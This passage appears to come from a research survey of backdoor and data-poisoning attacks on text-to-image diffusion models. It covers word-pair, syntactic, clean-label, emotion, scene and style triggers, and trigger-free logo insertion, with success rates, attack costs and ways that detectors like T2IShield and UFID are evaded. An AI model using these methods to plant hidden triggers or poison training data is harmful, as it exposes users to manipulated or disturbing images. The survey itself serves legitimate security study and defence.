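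The attack's success depends on the combination of words and target. With the top hat as the target for five different word pairs, the success rate ranged from 43.7% to 80.7%, while the clean model's rate never exceeded 10.7%. With "doctor" and "reading" as the trigger for five different targets, it ranged from 36.4% to 78.5%. The highest rate was for an old doctor, which the clean model already drew 59.3% of the time. Naseh and colleagues suspect that a target is easier to plant if the original training pictures already linked it to one of the words, as pictures of former presidents in top hats might. They tried too few combinations to settle this. They also ran the attack on Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoising network has a different design, and the bias increased in every category.

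To imitate an attacker who leaves samples on the web, Naseh and colleagues mixed 400 poisoned samples into training sets of 10,000 to 200,000 samples, then fine-tuned the model on them. Even in the largest set, where only 0.2% of the samples were poisoned, the model showed the bias much more often than the clean model did. This partly answers the doubt about whether such a backdoor survives among other people's pictures. However, they tested poisoning only in fine-tuning, because they could not afford to test it during the model's original training. In a collection the size of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-caption pairs, 400 samples would be one in a million.

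They estimate that the poisoned samples cost $10.73 to $15.73. Nearly all of that pays for about 500 images from a commercial generator, roughly 400 of which are usable. Using a language model to write the prompts costs less than a dollar. The estimate excludes the computing needed to fine-tune a model and the work of getting anyone to use it. An attacker who relies on a crawler to collect the samples doesn't have to pay for fine-tuning, but can't control whether the crawler collects them.

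Naseh and colleagues tried to produce the same biases with existing attacks. Nightshade, which uses poisoned images to corrupt a model's response to particular prompts, largely failed with 400 samples for each of five biases. It works best when the target is very different from what the prompt describes, but an image of a bald president still matches a prompt for a president. They also adapted the Rickrolling method to the top hat bias, but its success rate was relatively low.

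Searching for an unknown bias of this kind is difficult. The tool OpenBias uses a language model to propose prompts and possible biases, generates images from the prompts, and checks for each bias with a vision-language model. Naseh and colleagues ran it on their "doctor" model. The run took about 22,000 images and several hours, and race did not appear among the most strongly biased categories. OpenBias can find only biases that the language model proposes. A bias that appears mainly when two particular words are in the same prompt may also barely affect an average over many prompts.

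Detection is easier for a defender who already knows the trigger words, but even then one simple check gave only a modest signal. Naseh and colleagues took 100 prompts with both trigger words and 100 with only the noun, and sorted the model's latents into two groups by similarity. About 70% of the triggered prompts fell into one group for the "doctor" model, compared with 59% for a clean model.

### Whether a word pair is more than a longer token

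A composite trigger still consists of particular words, so a defender could in principle list every candidate. Chen and colleagues make this objection to fixed textual triggers in general and use it to argue for triggers based on meaning. But testing word pairs takes far more images than testing single words. Testing 10,000 words one at a time, with 20 images for each, takes 200,000 images. If half of the words are nouns and half are verbs and adjectives, there are 25 million ways to pair a noun with a verb or adjective, and testing them all would take 500 million images. The tester would also have to know what to look for, because a single image of a dark-skinned doctor is not evidence of a backdoor.

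Single words can partly trigger the backdoor, so a tester with a clean copy of the model could shorten the search. The tester would compare the two models one word at a time, then combine only the words that produce different results. This might work for "doctor" and "reading", where one word alone more than doubles the rate of the target. It would be much harder for the yellow wall, where one word raises the rate by less than two points.

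Naseh and colleagues planted the backdoor only on "doctor" and "reading", then replaced one of the words. The result is a stronger reason to treat a word pair as more than a fixed token.

| Word replaced | Replacement | Target with both words | Target with the replacement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | "nurse" | 72.5% | 35.0% |
| "doctor" | "physician" | 77.0% | 33.2% |
| "reading" | "studying" | 79.0% | 30.3% |
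| "reading" | "reviewing" | 77.9% | 32.2% |

These rates are close to the 80.8% for the original pair. There are no figures from a clean model, which might also generate more dark-skinned nurses than doctors, so it is unclear exactly how much of the effect comes from the backdoor. The pattern makes sense, however, because the text encoder gives related words similar vectors. The model appears to have learned a small area of meaning around each word.

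Unlike a Cyrillic o, these trigger words have related words that can also activate the backdoor. A service that blocked every prompt containing both "doctor" and "reading" would still let through prompts about a nurse reading or a doctor studying. These related words also take some control over when the backdoor fires away from the attacker and give testers more ways to trigger it by chance. Naseh and colleagues treat this as a side effect. They changed only one word at a time, so their results don't show whether the backdoor would survive a complete paraphrase.

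### Sentence structure as the trigger

A syntactic trigger is a grammatical sentence structure that activates the backdoor regardless of the words that fill it. For example, the invented sentences "When the rain stopped, the children ran outside" and "When the bell rang, the workers went home" have the same structure but different subjects and verbs. A backdoor triggered by this structure would respond to both, but not to "The children ran outside when the rain stopped", which keeps the words and meaning of the first sentence but changes the structure.

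The idea of using sentence structure as a trigger comes from research on language models, where Fanchao Qi and colleagues used it in *Hidden Killer* (2021). Zhang and three colleagues adapted it to image generators in *Trigger without Trace* (TwT), originally called Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA). *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* accepted the paper in 2026. They had previously developed the T2IShield detectors, and they built TwT to avoid the traces that T2IShield and UFID are designed to detect.

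Like Rickrolling, TwT alters the text encoder. Planting one backdoor took about 22 minutes on average.

The text encoder can learn to respond to grammar because its vectors already depend on word order and context. Zhang and colleagues start with two copies of a clean encoder and keep one unchanged as a reference. They train the other to turn any sentence with the chosen structure into the vectors for the target description, and to encode all other training sentences exactly as the reference does.

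The training sentences determine what the encoder learns. The triggered sentences share the chosen structure but cover many subjects and use a varied vocabulary, so no particular word predicts the target. The harmless sentences are close variants of the triggered ones, with the structure broken. Because the two groups share most of their words, the encoder has to distinguish them by structure. These variants serve the same purpose as the one-word clean samples in the composite attack.

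Moving, adding or removing a word can switch the backdoor off and restore the normal picture, because the encoder has learned to treat prompts that nearly match the trigger as harmless. The phrases that UFID appends to a prompt can therefore break the trigger. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this behavior with sample images, but they do not report how often near matches activate the backdoor.

TwT evades the attention-map detectors because of a third training goal, not because of rewording. Zhang and colleagues added this goal to penalize statistical differences between the attention maps of triggered and harmless prompts. Without it, one of the T2IShield detectors caught nearly every triggered prompt.

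TwT was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four targets and 100 new prompts for each. The target appeared for 97.5% of the triggered prompts. The two T2IShield detectors flagged 12 and 2 of the 400 triggered prompts (3.0% and 0.5%), and UFID flagged 3 (0.75%). On the unmodified model, the same three detectors flagged 9.64%, 6.34% and 15.42% of prompts. All three were therefore less likely to flag a triggered prompt than a harmless one, and stricter cut-offs would mostly have produced more false alarms. FID rose from 19.08 to 20.82, so ordinary image quality suffered only slightly.

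Zhang and colleagues also tried structures of four lengths. The success rate stayed above 94% for all of them, but longer structures reduced image quality more on harmless prompts. They suspect that longer sentences lead the encoder to associate unrelated words with the target.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence from *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, which rewords every prompt, partly with synonyms. The attacks' success rates fell from more than 97% to 0% for Rickrolling, 28% for VillanDiffusion and 35.5% for TwT. TwT probably remained more effective because a synonym usually leaves the grammar unchanged. "When the downpour stopped, the kids ran outside", for example, has new words but keeps the original structure. A defence against syntactic triggers would have to change the order of the sentence.

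At the strength tested, this defence also ruined images generated from harmless prompts, lowering their CLIP score from 23.41 to 13.27. Gentler rewording that changes the sentence structure but keeps the meaning might do less harm. Tools that automatically rewrite users' prompts before generation could accidentally break a syntactic trigger this way.

The composite attack's change to the image is hard to see, because the image matches the prompt and differs only in a detail. TwT's test targets were complete scenes, such as the Eiffel Tower lit up at midnight, whatever the sentence described. A user who asked for a dog in a yard and got the Eiffel Tower would certainly notice, but TwT conceals the cause, since the prompt is a readable sentence with no strange character or suspicious word.

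An innocent user is also unlikely to set off TwT, because Zhang and colleagues chose sentence structures that rarely occur in a large collection of real users' prompts, which often consist mainly of nouns and contain few verbs. The attacker would therefore usually have to supply the prompt, which makes TwT more like the Cyrillic o than like "doctor" and "reading". However, someone who pastes in a stranger's prompt would find TwT's trigger much harder to spot than a Cyrillic o.

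A syntactic trigger is still a fixed grammatical pattern. Software can label each word in a prompt by part of speech, so a defender who knew the trigger's structure could search for that sequence of labels as easily as for a string. Otherwise, the defender would have another long list of candidates to check. With 12 parts of speech, there are about 430 million possible sequences of eight labels, although ordinary English uses only a fraction of them.

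### Poisoned pairs that look right

In a clean-label attack, the captions match their pictures, so someone checking the dataset can't find the attacker's samples by looking for mismatches. The term comes from research on classifiers, which sort inputs into labelled categories. For text classifiers, *Kallima* (2022) contrasts clean-label attacks with the usual kind, which it calls poison-label. In a poison-label attack, the attacker takes examples from category A, adds the trigger and relabels them as B. This forces the classifier to associate the trigger with B, but a person reading the examples can see that the labels are wrong.

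In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to B, so every label stays correct. This makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the classifier can recognise those examples as B from their ordinary content and may never learn to use the trigger. *Kallima* changes the examples so that their ordinary content is harder to learn from, which makes the classifier rely more on the trigger.

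In an image generator's training data, the caption takes the place of the label, so a dirty-label sample might pair a picture of a zebra with the caption "a beautiful cat". *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes an attack in which the picture and caption match. The attacker adds nearly invisible noise to the picture and uses a caption that combines a synonym with a restructured sentence, so the trigger depends on both word choice and grammar. The abstract calls this trigger "semantic", but it is not a meaning that works in many different wordings.

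The paper presents this as the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models, but whether it is the first depends on the definition of "clean-label". Naseh and colleagues also used captions that fit their pictures. For example, "a president writing a letter" accurately describes a picture of a bald president in a red tie writing a letter, though it leaves out the baldness and the tie. But their target is plainly visible in the poisoned pictures, so someone who looked at many of them together might notice the pattern. In the CVPR attack, the poisoned picture looks like an ordinary picture of what the caption describes. The target, such as harmful or inappropriate content, appears only when the trained model receives the trigger.

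The abstract of *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports high success but gives no numbers. PaperNotes' machine-written summary of the paper gives an average success rate of 97.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the only model tested. According to the summary, the attack also needed clean samples that had only the trigger word or only the trigger sentence structure. Adding these samples reduced how often either one alone set off the backdoor from more than 80% of the time to less than 5%. These figures should carry little weight until someone checks them against the full paper, but the effect of the clean samples agrees with what Naseh and colleagues found for word pairs.

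PaperNotes also describes a test in which three people reviewed 50 poisoned pairs mixed with 150 clean ones and judged every poisoned pair to be consistent. This is expected if the attack works as described, because the reviewers were checking the accuracy of the captions, and the poisoned pairs have accurate captions.

A reviewer approving a dataset can catch careless or dirty-label poisoning by checking whether captions match their pictures, but this check is little help against clean-label poisoning. Reading more samples does not help much either. If 400 of 200,000 pairs were poisoned, a reviewer who read 1,000 pairs at random would see about two poisoned ones, and both captions would be true.

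## Meanings and emotions as triggers

A syntactic trigger usually still works when the words of a prompt change, but not when the sentence structure changes. A semantic trigger is a meaning, so it should still work when both change. If the meaning is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, both "The cat chased a butterfly across the yard" and "Out in the garden, a kitten runs after a butterfly" should activate the backdoor.

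### Why a meaning can act as a trigger

Chen and colleagues compared eleven wordings and found that their vectors were similar and their values even more so. This is plausible, because the values determine what a word contributes to the picture, and paraphrases describe the same picture. If an attacker changes the projection matrices so that some wordings produce the target, other wordings with nearby vectors will probably produce it too.

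Chen and colleagues support this with an inequality:

‖K(y) − K(y′)‖ ≤ ε ‖W_K‖

Here y and y′ are two wordings of one meaning, and K(y) and K(y′) are their keys. The encoder's outputs for the two wordings differ by at most ε. W_K is the matrix that turns those outputs into keys, and ‖W_K‖ is its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying by W_K can enlarge a difference by at most a factor of ‖W_K‖, so if the outputs differ by at most 0.1 and ‖W_K‖ is 4, the keys differ by at most 0.4. The same holds for the values. Under mild assumptions, Chen and colleagues show that the difference in the output of the whole cross-attention layer is also at most proportional to ε. An edit that moves one wording close to the target therefore also moves wordings with similar encoder outputs close to it.

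The inequality assumes that paraphrases have similar encoder outputs, which needs to be measured. It also compares those outputs position by position, so moving a word counts as a difference even if the meaning stays the same. Most importantly, it applies to every nearby prompt, regardless of meaning. "A rabbit chased a butterfly across the yard" is also near the trigger, so the argument that explains why paraphrases work also predicts some accidental activations.

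Both effects appeared in earlier work with a harmless purpose. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted to change what a model draws by default, for example by making roses blue unless the prompt gives another colour. They edited the same key and value projections, using one pair of prompts for each change. They tested 104 edits on related prompts, which should change, and on neighbouring prompts, which should not. After an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", for example, a puppy should be green but a cat should not.

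The edits raised the share of images with the new attribute from 12.3% to 69.0% for related prompts, but for neighbouring prompts, the share of images that correctly lacked it fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. Orgad and colleagues could reduce this unwanted effect on neighbouring prompts by keeping the new matrices closer to the originals, but the edits then worked on fewer related prompts.

Other measurements suggest that CLIP is much less stable when text is reworded. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) used several versions of CLIP to search roughly a million video frames with 190 queries, before and after rewording them. Paraphrases and synonyms greatly changed which frames ranked highest. Even adding a full stop to the end of a query had some effect.

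These results are compatible with semantic triggers. A search picks a few frames out of a million, many of which probably have almost the same score, so a slight shift in the query's vector can reorder them. A backdoor works if the paraphrase lands anywhere in the region that produces the target. But the results suggest that an attacker who plants a backdoor with one wording can't assume that every other wording will work. Chen and colleagues' own attack had a low or unstable success rate when they planted it with only a few wordings.

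### Poisoning that spreads to related prompts

Data poisoning can also change a model's response to a meaning without creating a backdoor. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, poisoned training data so that a model would draw the wrong thing for an everyday word, such as a cat for "dog". The attack has no hidden condition and breaks the model's response to the word itself. It requires only adding samples to the training data. They proposed it as a way for artists to deter companies from training on their work without permission.

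A user might try to avoid the damage by asking for a "big puppy" instead of a dog. To test this, Shan and colleagues measured how poisoning one concept affected others at various distances from it in the text encoder's space. The table gives the share of images that a classifier judged to show something other than the requested concept. The model was SDXL, further trained on 100,000 clean samples and 100, 200 or 300 poisoned ones.

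| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts at that distance (average) | 100 poisoned samples | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models scored below 8% on this measure, so the last row shows no sign of damage. At shorter distances, the effect weakens gradually as distance increases, and adding poison samples extends it to more distant concepts. With 100 samples, concepts at a distance of 6 to 9 were mostly intact, but with 300 the model got more than half of those images wrong.

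Poisoning a concept can also affect prompts that are not close to it in the encoder's space. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed on a request for a painting by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, although the request didn't mention fantasy. The model presumably learned to associate Whelan with fantasy art from its training pictures. A list of synonyms for the poisoned concept would miss such associations.

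*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies the same spread in an attack that produces hateful images from innocent requests. The attacker fine-tunes the model to answer a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" with a known hateful meme. The attack didn't depend on the exact wording. Asking for "an image" or "a picture" of a cat produced results about as similar to the meme (80.5% and 82.1%) as asking for "a photo" did (80.9%). These percentages measure the similarity between images, not the share of successful attempts.

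The model also generated the meme's features when prompted for a dog, an airplane or a truck. To find out why, Wu and colleagues had a clean model generate images of the same subjects and measured how similar they were to its images of cats. The greater the similarity, the more the poisoning affected that prompt. Even the truck images were about 60% similar to the cat images, so concepts that people see as unrelated may be less separate in the model.

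The spread made the attack easy to notice. In the worst of four cases, FID rose from 40.4 to 91.9. When Wu and colleagues added a clean picture of a dog to the training data, the model drew dogs, airplanes and trucks properly again, and FID fell to 49.4. Clean pictures of cartoon cars helped much less. Images of dogs were still almost as similar to the meme as images of cats were (80.2% and 81.2%). Clean training therefore spreads to related concepts much as poisoning does.

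Nightshade didn't affect distant concepts, but Wu and colleagues' basic attack (USENIX Security, 2025) also damaged images of trucks, probably because the training data differed. Shan and colleagues mixed their poison with 100,000 clean samples, whereas the basic attack used only 20 pictures of the meme. Without clean pictures to preserve other concepts, the whole model may have drifted towards the meme. The link between similarity and damage is therefore better evidence about the role of meaning than the damage to trucks is. Wu and colleagues also tested only prompts about a single concept, so their results don't show how the poisoning would spread among prompts for complete scenes.

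### An emotion as the trigger

In *EmoAttack*, the trigger is an emotion. A user who asks for a dog on the grass gets an ordinary dog, but a user who asks for a sorrowful dog gets a disturbing picture chosen by the attacker. People often put emotional words in their prompts, so they would set off the backdoor themselves. In the paper's scenario, the attacker matches the images to the fears or past experiences of a particular group, such as war veterans.

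The researchers first tried DreamBooth, a common personalization method. After training with "sad", the model produced the target when prompted for a sad dog but not for a doleful one. They attribute this to the way DreamBooth links the pictures to a single term. The training doesn't show the model that "sad" stands for a wider group of words, so the model can meet the training objective by changing its response to "sad" alone.

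They then fine-tuned the model on several emotional words in turn, using the same target pictures each time. The target now appeared for other sad words, but also for prompts with no emotion. The paper doesn't explain this in detail, but the likely reason is that the emotional word changed while the dog, the grass and the target pictures stayed the same, so the model could link the target to the dog. Word pairs have the same problem, which Naseh and colleagues reduced with clean samples.

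The final method, EmoBooth, treats the emotion as a cluster in the text encoder's space. A language model writes many sentences that express the emotion in different words. EmoBooth finds the centre of their vectors and draws its training captions from near that centre, so the model associates the target with the whole group of words. It also removes the emotional words from the captions and pairs these neutral versions with normal pictures, which trains the model to respond to the emotion rather than the rest of the caption when producing the target.

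To test the method, the researchers built a dataset of 70 attacks, each pairing a set of target pictures with one emotion. The pictures cover 11 negative situations, including war, injury and disaster. In some attacks, the target picture replaces whatever the user requested. In others, it keeps the requested subject but adds violence, which is harder to recognise as an attack.

For each set of results, the researchers attacked a model and generated 640 images from 50 neutral sentences and 30 emotional ones. They used CLIP to measure how closely the images resembled the target pictures, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. They didn't report an attack success rate. They repeated the test with two earlier attacks adapted to emotions. One used a single emotional word for each emotion, and the other was the personalization attack by Huang and colleagues.

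In the five sets where the target replaced the requested picture, EmoBooth's similarity scores for sadness, anger and isolation averaged 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the single-word attack and 0.53 for the attack by Huang and colleagues. EmoBooth's advantage was smaller when the target kept the requested subject. In one of those sets, it scored 0.81 for sadness and the single-word attack scored 0.80.

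Images from the attack that scored 0.53 looked clearly different from the target. The single-word attack scored 0.68, which suggests that it worked for some of the emotional sentences. A link to one word may therefore carry over to synonyms more than the first DreamBooth experiment implied, although some of the test sentences may have contained the trigger word itself. That DreamBooth experiment is based on a few sample images, so it shows that the generalisation can fail but not how often.

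Average similarity also doesn't show how often the attack works. An average of 0.75 could mean that every image partly resembles the target, or that most match it closely and the others don't match at all. EmoBooth's results for sadness in one set varied a great deal, averaging 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The paper doesn't report a false trigger rate either, only how closely images from neutral sentences resembled normal pictures.

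A repair experiment gives better evidence that the backdoor responds to more than a list of separate words. The researchers retrained an attacked model to draw normal pictures for "doleful". This worked, but the model still produced the target for "sad" and "sorrowful". When they retrained it on both "doleful" and "woeful", "sorrowful" also became harmless, even though it wasn't in the retraining. The repair had started to spread through the group, as the clean pictures did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A user who fixes only one trigger word could easily believe that the backdoor is gone when other words still activate it.

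The trigger in *EmoAttack* is narrower than emotion in general, because every training sentence had to contain both an emotional word and a chosen subject, such as a dog. The results therefore don't show that sadness would activate the backdoor for other subjects, or that a sad scene described without emotional words, such as a dog waiting beside its owner's grave, would activate it.

### A scene as the trigger

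SemBD's trigger is a whole scene, made up of a subject, action, object and setting. The attack edits the projection matrices so that several wordings of the scene produce keys and values close to those a clean model produces for the target description. The edit must also keep the keys and values for fragments of the scene, such as "the cat in the yard", close to the clean model's for the same fragments. EvilEdit used the same two requirements, but for one phrase and its individual words.

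Chen and colleagues presented SemBD at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and described it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first semantic backdoor for text-to-image models. They don't cite *EmoAttack*, which appeared in 2024. The term "semantic trigger" has a different meaning in each paper: a single quality that many words can express in *EmoAttack*, and a combination of four elements that must all be present in SemBD. Both fit the broad definition of a meaning that works in many wordings, so SemBD is the first only if "semantic" refers to a whole scene.

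Chen and colleagues tested the backdoor on 100 paraphrases that they had not used to plant it, all written by the language model GPT-5. The target appeared every time on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The paraphrases varied considerably, with CLIP similarities to the original wordings between 0.65 and 0.94, and one example replaced some of the words with emoji. The backdoor also worked with different scenes. Across five pairs of triggers and targets, the success rate averaged 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL.

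This is stronger evidence than *EmoAttack* provides, because the successes were on wordings that the attack had never used. Although all 100 paraphrases succeeded, the failure rate on similar ones could still be as high as about 3%. Real users may also describe the scene in ways that GPT-5 did not, such as in a list of keywords or in the middle of a much longer prompt.

### How sharp the boundary is

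Chen and colleagues also tested prompts with part of the trigger scene missing, where the full trigger was a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. Each row of the table after the first covers 100 prompts that differ from the full trigger in a particular way. The similarity columns give the average CLIP similarity to the full trigger.

| Prompt | False trigger rate, SD 1.5 | False trigger rate, SDXL | Similarity, SD 1.5 | Similarity, SDXL |
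|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger, for comparison | – | – | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Setting missing | 17.8% | 30.0% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Two elements missing | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Three elements missing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Similar scene, such as a dog chasing the butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
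| Unrelated scene | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.19 | 0.78 |

The similarity scores can be compared only within one model. On SDXL, even unrelated prompts score 0.78, so the gap between 0.91 and 0.94 is larger than it looks.

The boundary is fairly sharp, considering how close these prompts are to the trigger. Removing the setting lowers the success rate from 100% to 17.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and removing a second element brings it close to zero on both models. Near the boundary, however, the target appears in some images and not in others. On SDXL, more than a third of the prompts without a cat activated the backdoor.

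Of the trigger's elements, the object matters most, since the backdoor almost never activates without the butterfly. The setting may matter little because a cat chasing a butterfly already suggests a garden. The high activation rate on SDXL when the subject is missing is harder to explain. In the published examples of those prompts, the butterfly flies away by itself, so both the cat and the chase are missing. Yet these prompts activated the backdoor far more often than other prompts missing two elements.

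Distance from the trigger alone can't explain the pattern. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, some full paraphrases activated the backdoor with a similarity to the trigger of only 0.65. Prompts without the action were closer, averaging 0.76, but activated it only 14.5% of the time. The second requirement in the edit is probably responsible, because it pushes incomplete prompts away from the target even when they are close to the trigger. Without it, incomplete prompts activated the backdoor 77.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.9% on SDXL. The backdoor would therefore respond to a much larger and less clearly defined range of prompts without this requirement, as Nightshade's effects and the edits by Orgad and colleagues did.

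With the requirement in place, Chen and colleagues report overall false trigger rates of 3.0% and 5.7%. Several rates in the table are higher, apparently because the prompts differ. The overall rates come from the kind of fragments that the edit holds fixed, while the table uses newly written incomplete sentences, so the table is a better guide to what users would experience. Enforcing the requirement more strictly did not reliably sharpen the boundary on SDXL. In one test, it lowered the success rate to 72.6% while the false trigger rate rose to 10.3%.

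A tester can find this backdoor without guessing the whole trigger, because prompts that match only part of it sometimes produce the target. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ten images from prompts that lack only the setting would have about an 86% chance of including the target at least once, assuming each prompt produces it at the average rate. The target in this test was an astronaut on a horse on Mars, so one accidental appearance would be enough to raise suspicion. But the tester would first have to think of combining a cat, a butterfly and a chase. With only 100 subjects, 100 actions and 100 objects to choose from, there are a million combinations, so generating ten images for each would take ten million images.

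Prompts with only one or two elements of the scene almost never activated the backdoor, so testing single words and then adding more would not reveal it. That method might expose a two-word trigger if one of the words sometimes activates the backdoor alone. Chen and colleagues also found that existing detectors flagged only 2% to 25.8% of the fully triggered prompts.

None of their test categories covers prompts that keep all four elements but swap their roles, such as a butterfly chasing a cat in a yard. Tran and Rossetto found that CLIP often ignores word order, and they cite earlier work in which CLIP-like models did little better than chance at matching pictures to captions that differed only in word order. The encoder may therefore give the reversed prompt nearly the same vectors as the original, and the backdoor might respond to it even though it means something else.

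## Style cues as triggers, and manipulation without any trigger

Many different words can express an artistic style, as they can an emotion, so a style might also work as a trigger. Several papers describe "style backdoors", but in most of them the style is the target and the trigger is still a token.

### Style as the target

BadT2I is a typical example. In one version, Zhai and colleagues used an invisible character as the trigger and a black-and-white photo as the target. "A dog runs across the field" produces an ordinary picture of a dog, but adding the invisible character makes the picture black and white. The black-and-white style appeared in 75.7% of triggered images. When the target was an oil painting or a watercolour, the rates were 64.9% and 60.1%, while a small patch of pixels appeared in up to 98.8%. *BlackMirror* also lists "pixel art" among the targets of attacks triggered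 by characters or tokens.

When a fixed token triggers a style, the token is no harder to find by screening prompts than in any other fixed-token attack. When the style itself is the trigger, a user who supplies or requests something in that style gets a target that may be unrelated to it.

### The style of an input picture

In *Gungnir*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a style-triggered backdoor for image-to-image generation, where the user supplies a picture along with the prompt. The program adds noise to the picture's latent and then denoises it, guided by the prompt, so the result keeps some of the original's layout and look. In the main test, the trigger was the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Any input picture in that style was supposed to make the model produce one particular image, regardless of the picture's subject.

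The attacker must control the model's training and get people to download the trained model. Anyone who then uses a picture in the chosen style could set off the backdoor by accident, or the attacker could supply such a picture.

Ordinary backdoor training failed to plant the style trigger and damaged the model. A second version produced the target for every input picture, apparently because the model responded to noise as if it were the trigger. Zhang and colleagues solved this by confining the backdoor to the last part of denoising, when the image is nearly finished and its style is recognisable.

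The final version succeeded 61.5% of the time, judged by how closely the output resembled the target image. Zhang and colleagues list this rate beside 99.5% for VillanDiffusion and 97.25% for Rickrolling. Those two rates also appear in the earlier comparison of attacks with text triggers, so the three figures probably don't come from a single test.

Two defences, Elijah and TERD, detected none of the attacks, although the researchers gave them 50 trigger pictures with the matching prompts and target images. Both try to reconstruct a hidden trigger from the model, but Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *BadBlocks* that they focus mainly on triggers in the starting noise. The 0% detection rate therefore shows that these two defences don't cover style triggers, which other methods might still detect. *BadBlocks* shares an author with *Gungnir* and cites it as an example of a style trigger,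 but its own experiments use only characters and a phrase as triggers, so they don't independently confirm the result.

It is also unclear what the model learned to recognise. The training pictures for each style came from one image generator imitating one reference picture, so the model may have learned that generator's version of *Starry Night*. The paper describes no test with real paintings and gives no false trigger rate for pictures in other styles, which matters because an earlier version responded to everything. The researchers measured FID on images generated from ordinary captions, which wouldn't reveal false triggers from pictures in other styles.

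### Styles named in a prompt

If a prompt names a style, a filter can search for the words, such as "Van Gogh". If the style comes from an input picture instead, the picture enters the model as a latent and the accompanying prompt can be completely ordinary, so a defence that reads only prompts cannot detect it.

Zhang and colleagues report that their backdoor also works in text-to-image generation. If a prompt leads the model to draw in the trigger style, the half-finished image already has that style when the last part of denoising begins, and the backdoor can respond to it. The prompt's wording would matter only through its effect on the image. This would be a true style trigger for text prompts, but the evidence is one figure, with no table of success rates or false trigger rates. The attack also requires the model to draw the style well, and they attribute many of the failures in their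 main test to poor style reproduction.

The other evidence concerns particular style words, such as "cinematic", which Naseh and colleagues paired with "professor" to produce images of female professors. Their separate results for each word show how much the style word contributed.

| Words in the prompt | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| "professor" and "cinematic" | 68.5% | 8.6% |
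| "professor" only | 59.7% | 14.7% |
| "cinematic" only | 37.9% | 15.8% |

Adding "cinematic" to prompts with "professor" raised the rate by only about nine percentage points. The style word had an effect of its own, more than doubling the clean model's rate, but the noun accounted for most of the result.

Jang and colleagues tested a similar phrase, "4K, high quality", which people add to prompts on many subjects. They altered 25% of the training pictures to include a logo and added the phrase only to those pictures' captions. The logo then appeared in 65% of the images generated from prompts with the phrase. Although the phrase describes quality more than style, the result also shows that a general description of how a picture should look can act as a trigger.

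Neither experiment tested paraphrases, such as "like a film still" for "cinematic". Related wordings might work to some extent, as "physician" did in place of "doctor". There is therefore very little evidence that a style can act as a text trigger across many different wordings. *EmoAttack* and SemBD provide much better evidence for emotions and scenes.

### Logos without a trigger

Attacks that promote a brand usually have a trigger. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025), the word "boy" makes a Nike logo appear. In *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025), the word "cola" makes Pepsi appear, with a clearly recognisable logo in 54.8% of images late in fine-tuning. The Silent Branding Attack has no trigger and is designed to make a brand's logo appear whatever the user requests.

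The attack relies on models learning what repeats across their training images. Jang and colleagues first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every sample image they show, including one prompted with "a cozy campfire scene". The model probably learned the toy as part of any picture because no word in the captions accounted for it.

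They then automated the insertion of logos into existing training pictures, blending each logo into the scene and leaving the caption unchanged. The attacker only has to publish the altered dataset and doesn't need to know which model the victim will train. The attack worked on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, a newer generator with a different design.

The main tests used either 3,000 pictures from the image generator Midjourney or 78 tarot cards, used to teach a model one artistic style. Jang and colleagues generated 100 images with each trained model, using new prompts that didn't mention a logo, then checked the images for the logo with a detector. The results without a trigger are averages over eight invented logos. The table also includes their two versions with a trigger for comparison.

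| Share of training pictures with the logo | No trigger, Midjourney | No trigger, tarot | Trigger "4K, high quality", Midjourney | Trigger "backpack", Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | – | – |

The attack needs far more altered pictures without a trigger. With a trigger, altering 5% of the pictures had about the same effect as altering all of them without one. The trigger-free version therefore suits an attacker who publishes a complete dataset much better than one who leaves a few hundred pictures on the web for a crawler to find, as in Naseh and colleagues' scenario.

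When the detector flagged a logo, human judges and GPT-4o each agreed about 85% of the time. If the same agreement rate applies to the 45% result, people would confirm a logo in about 38% of the images. That estimate doesn't include logos the detector missed. The table also has no row for a model trained without altered pictures, so false alarms could account for part of the lowest rates.

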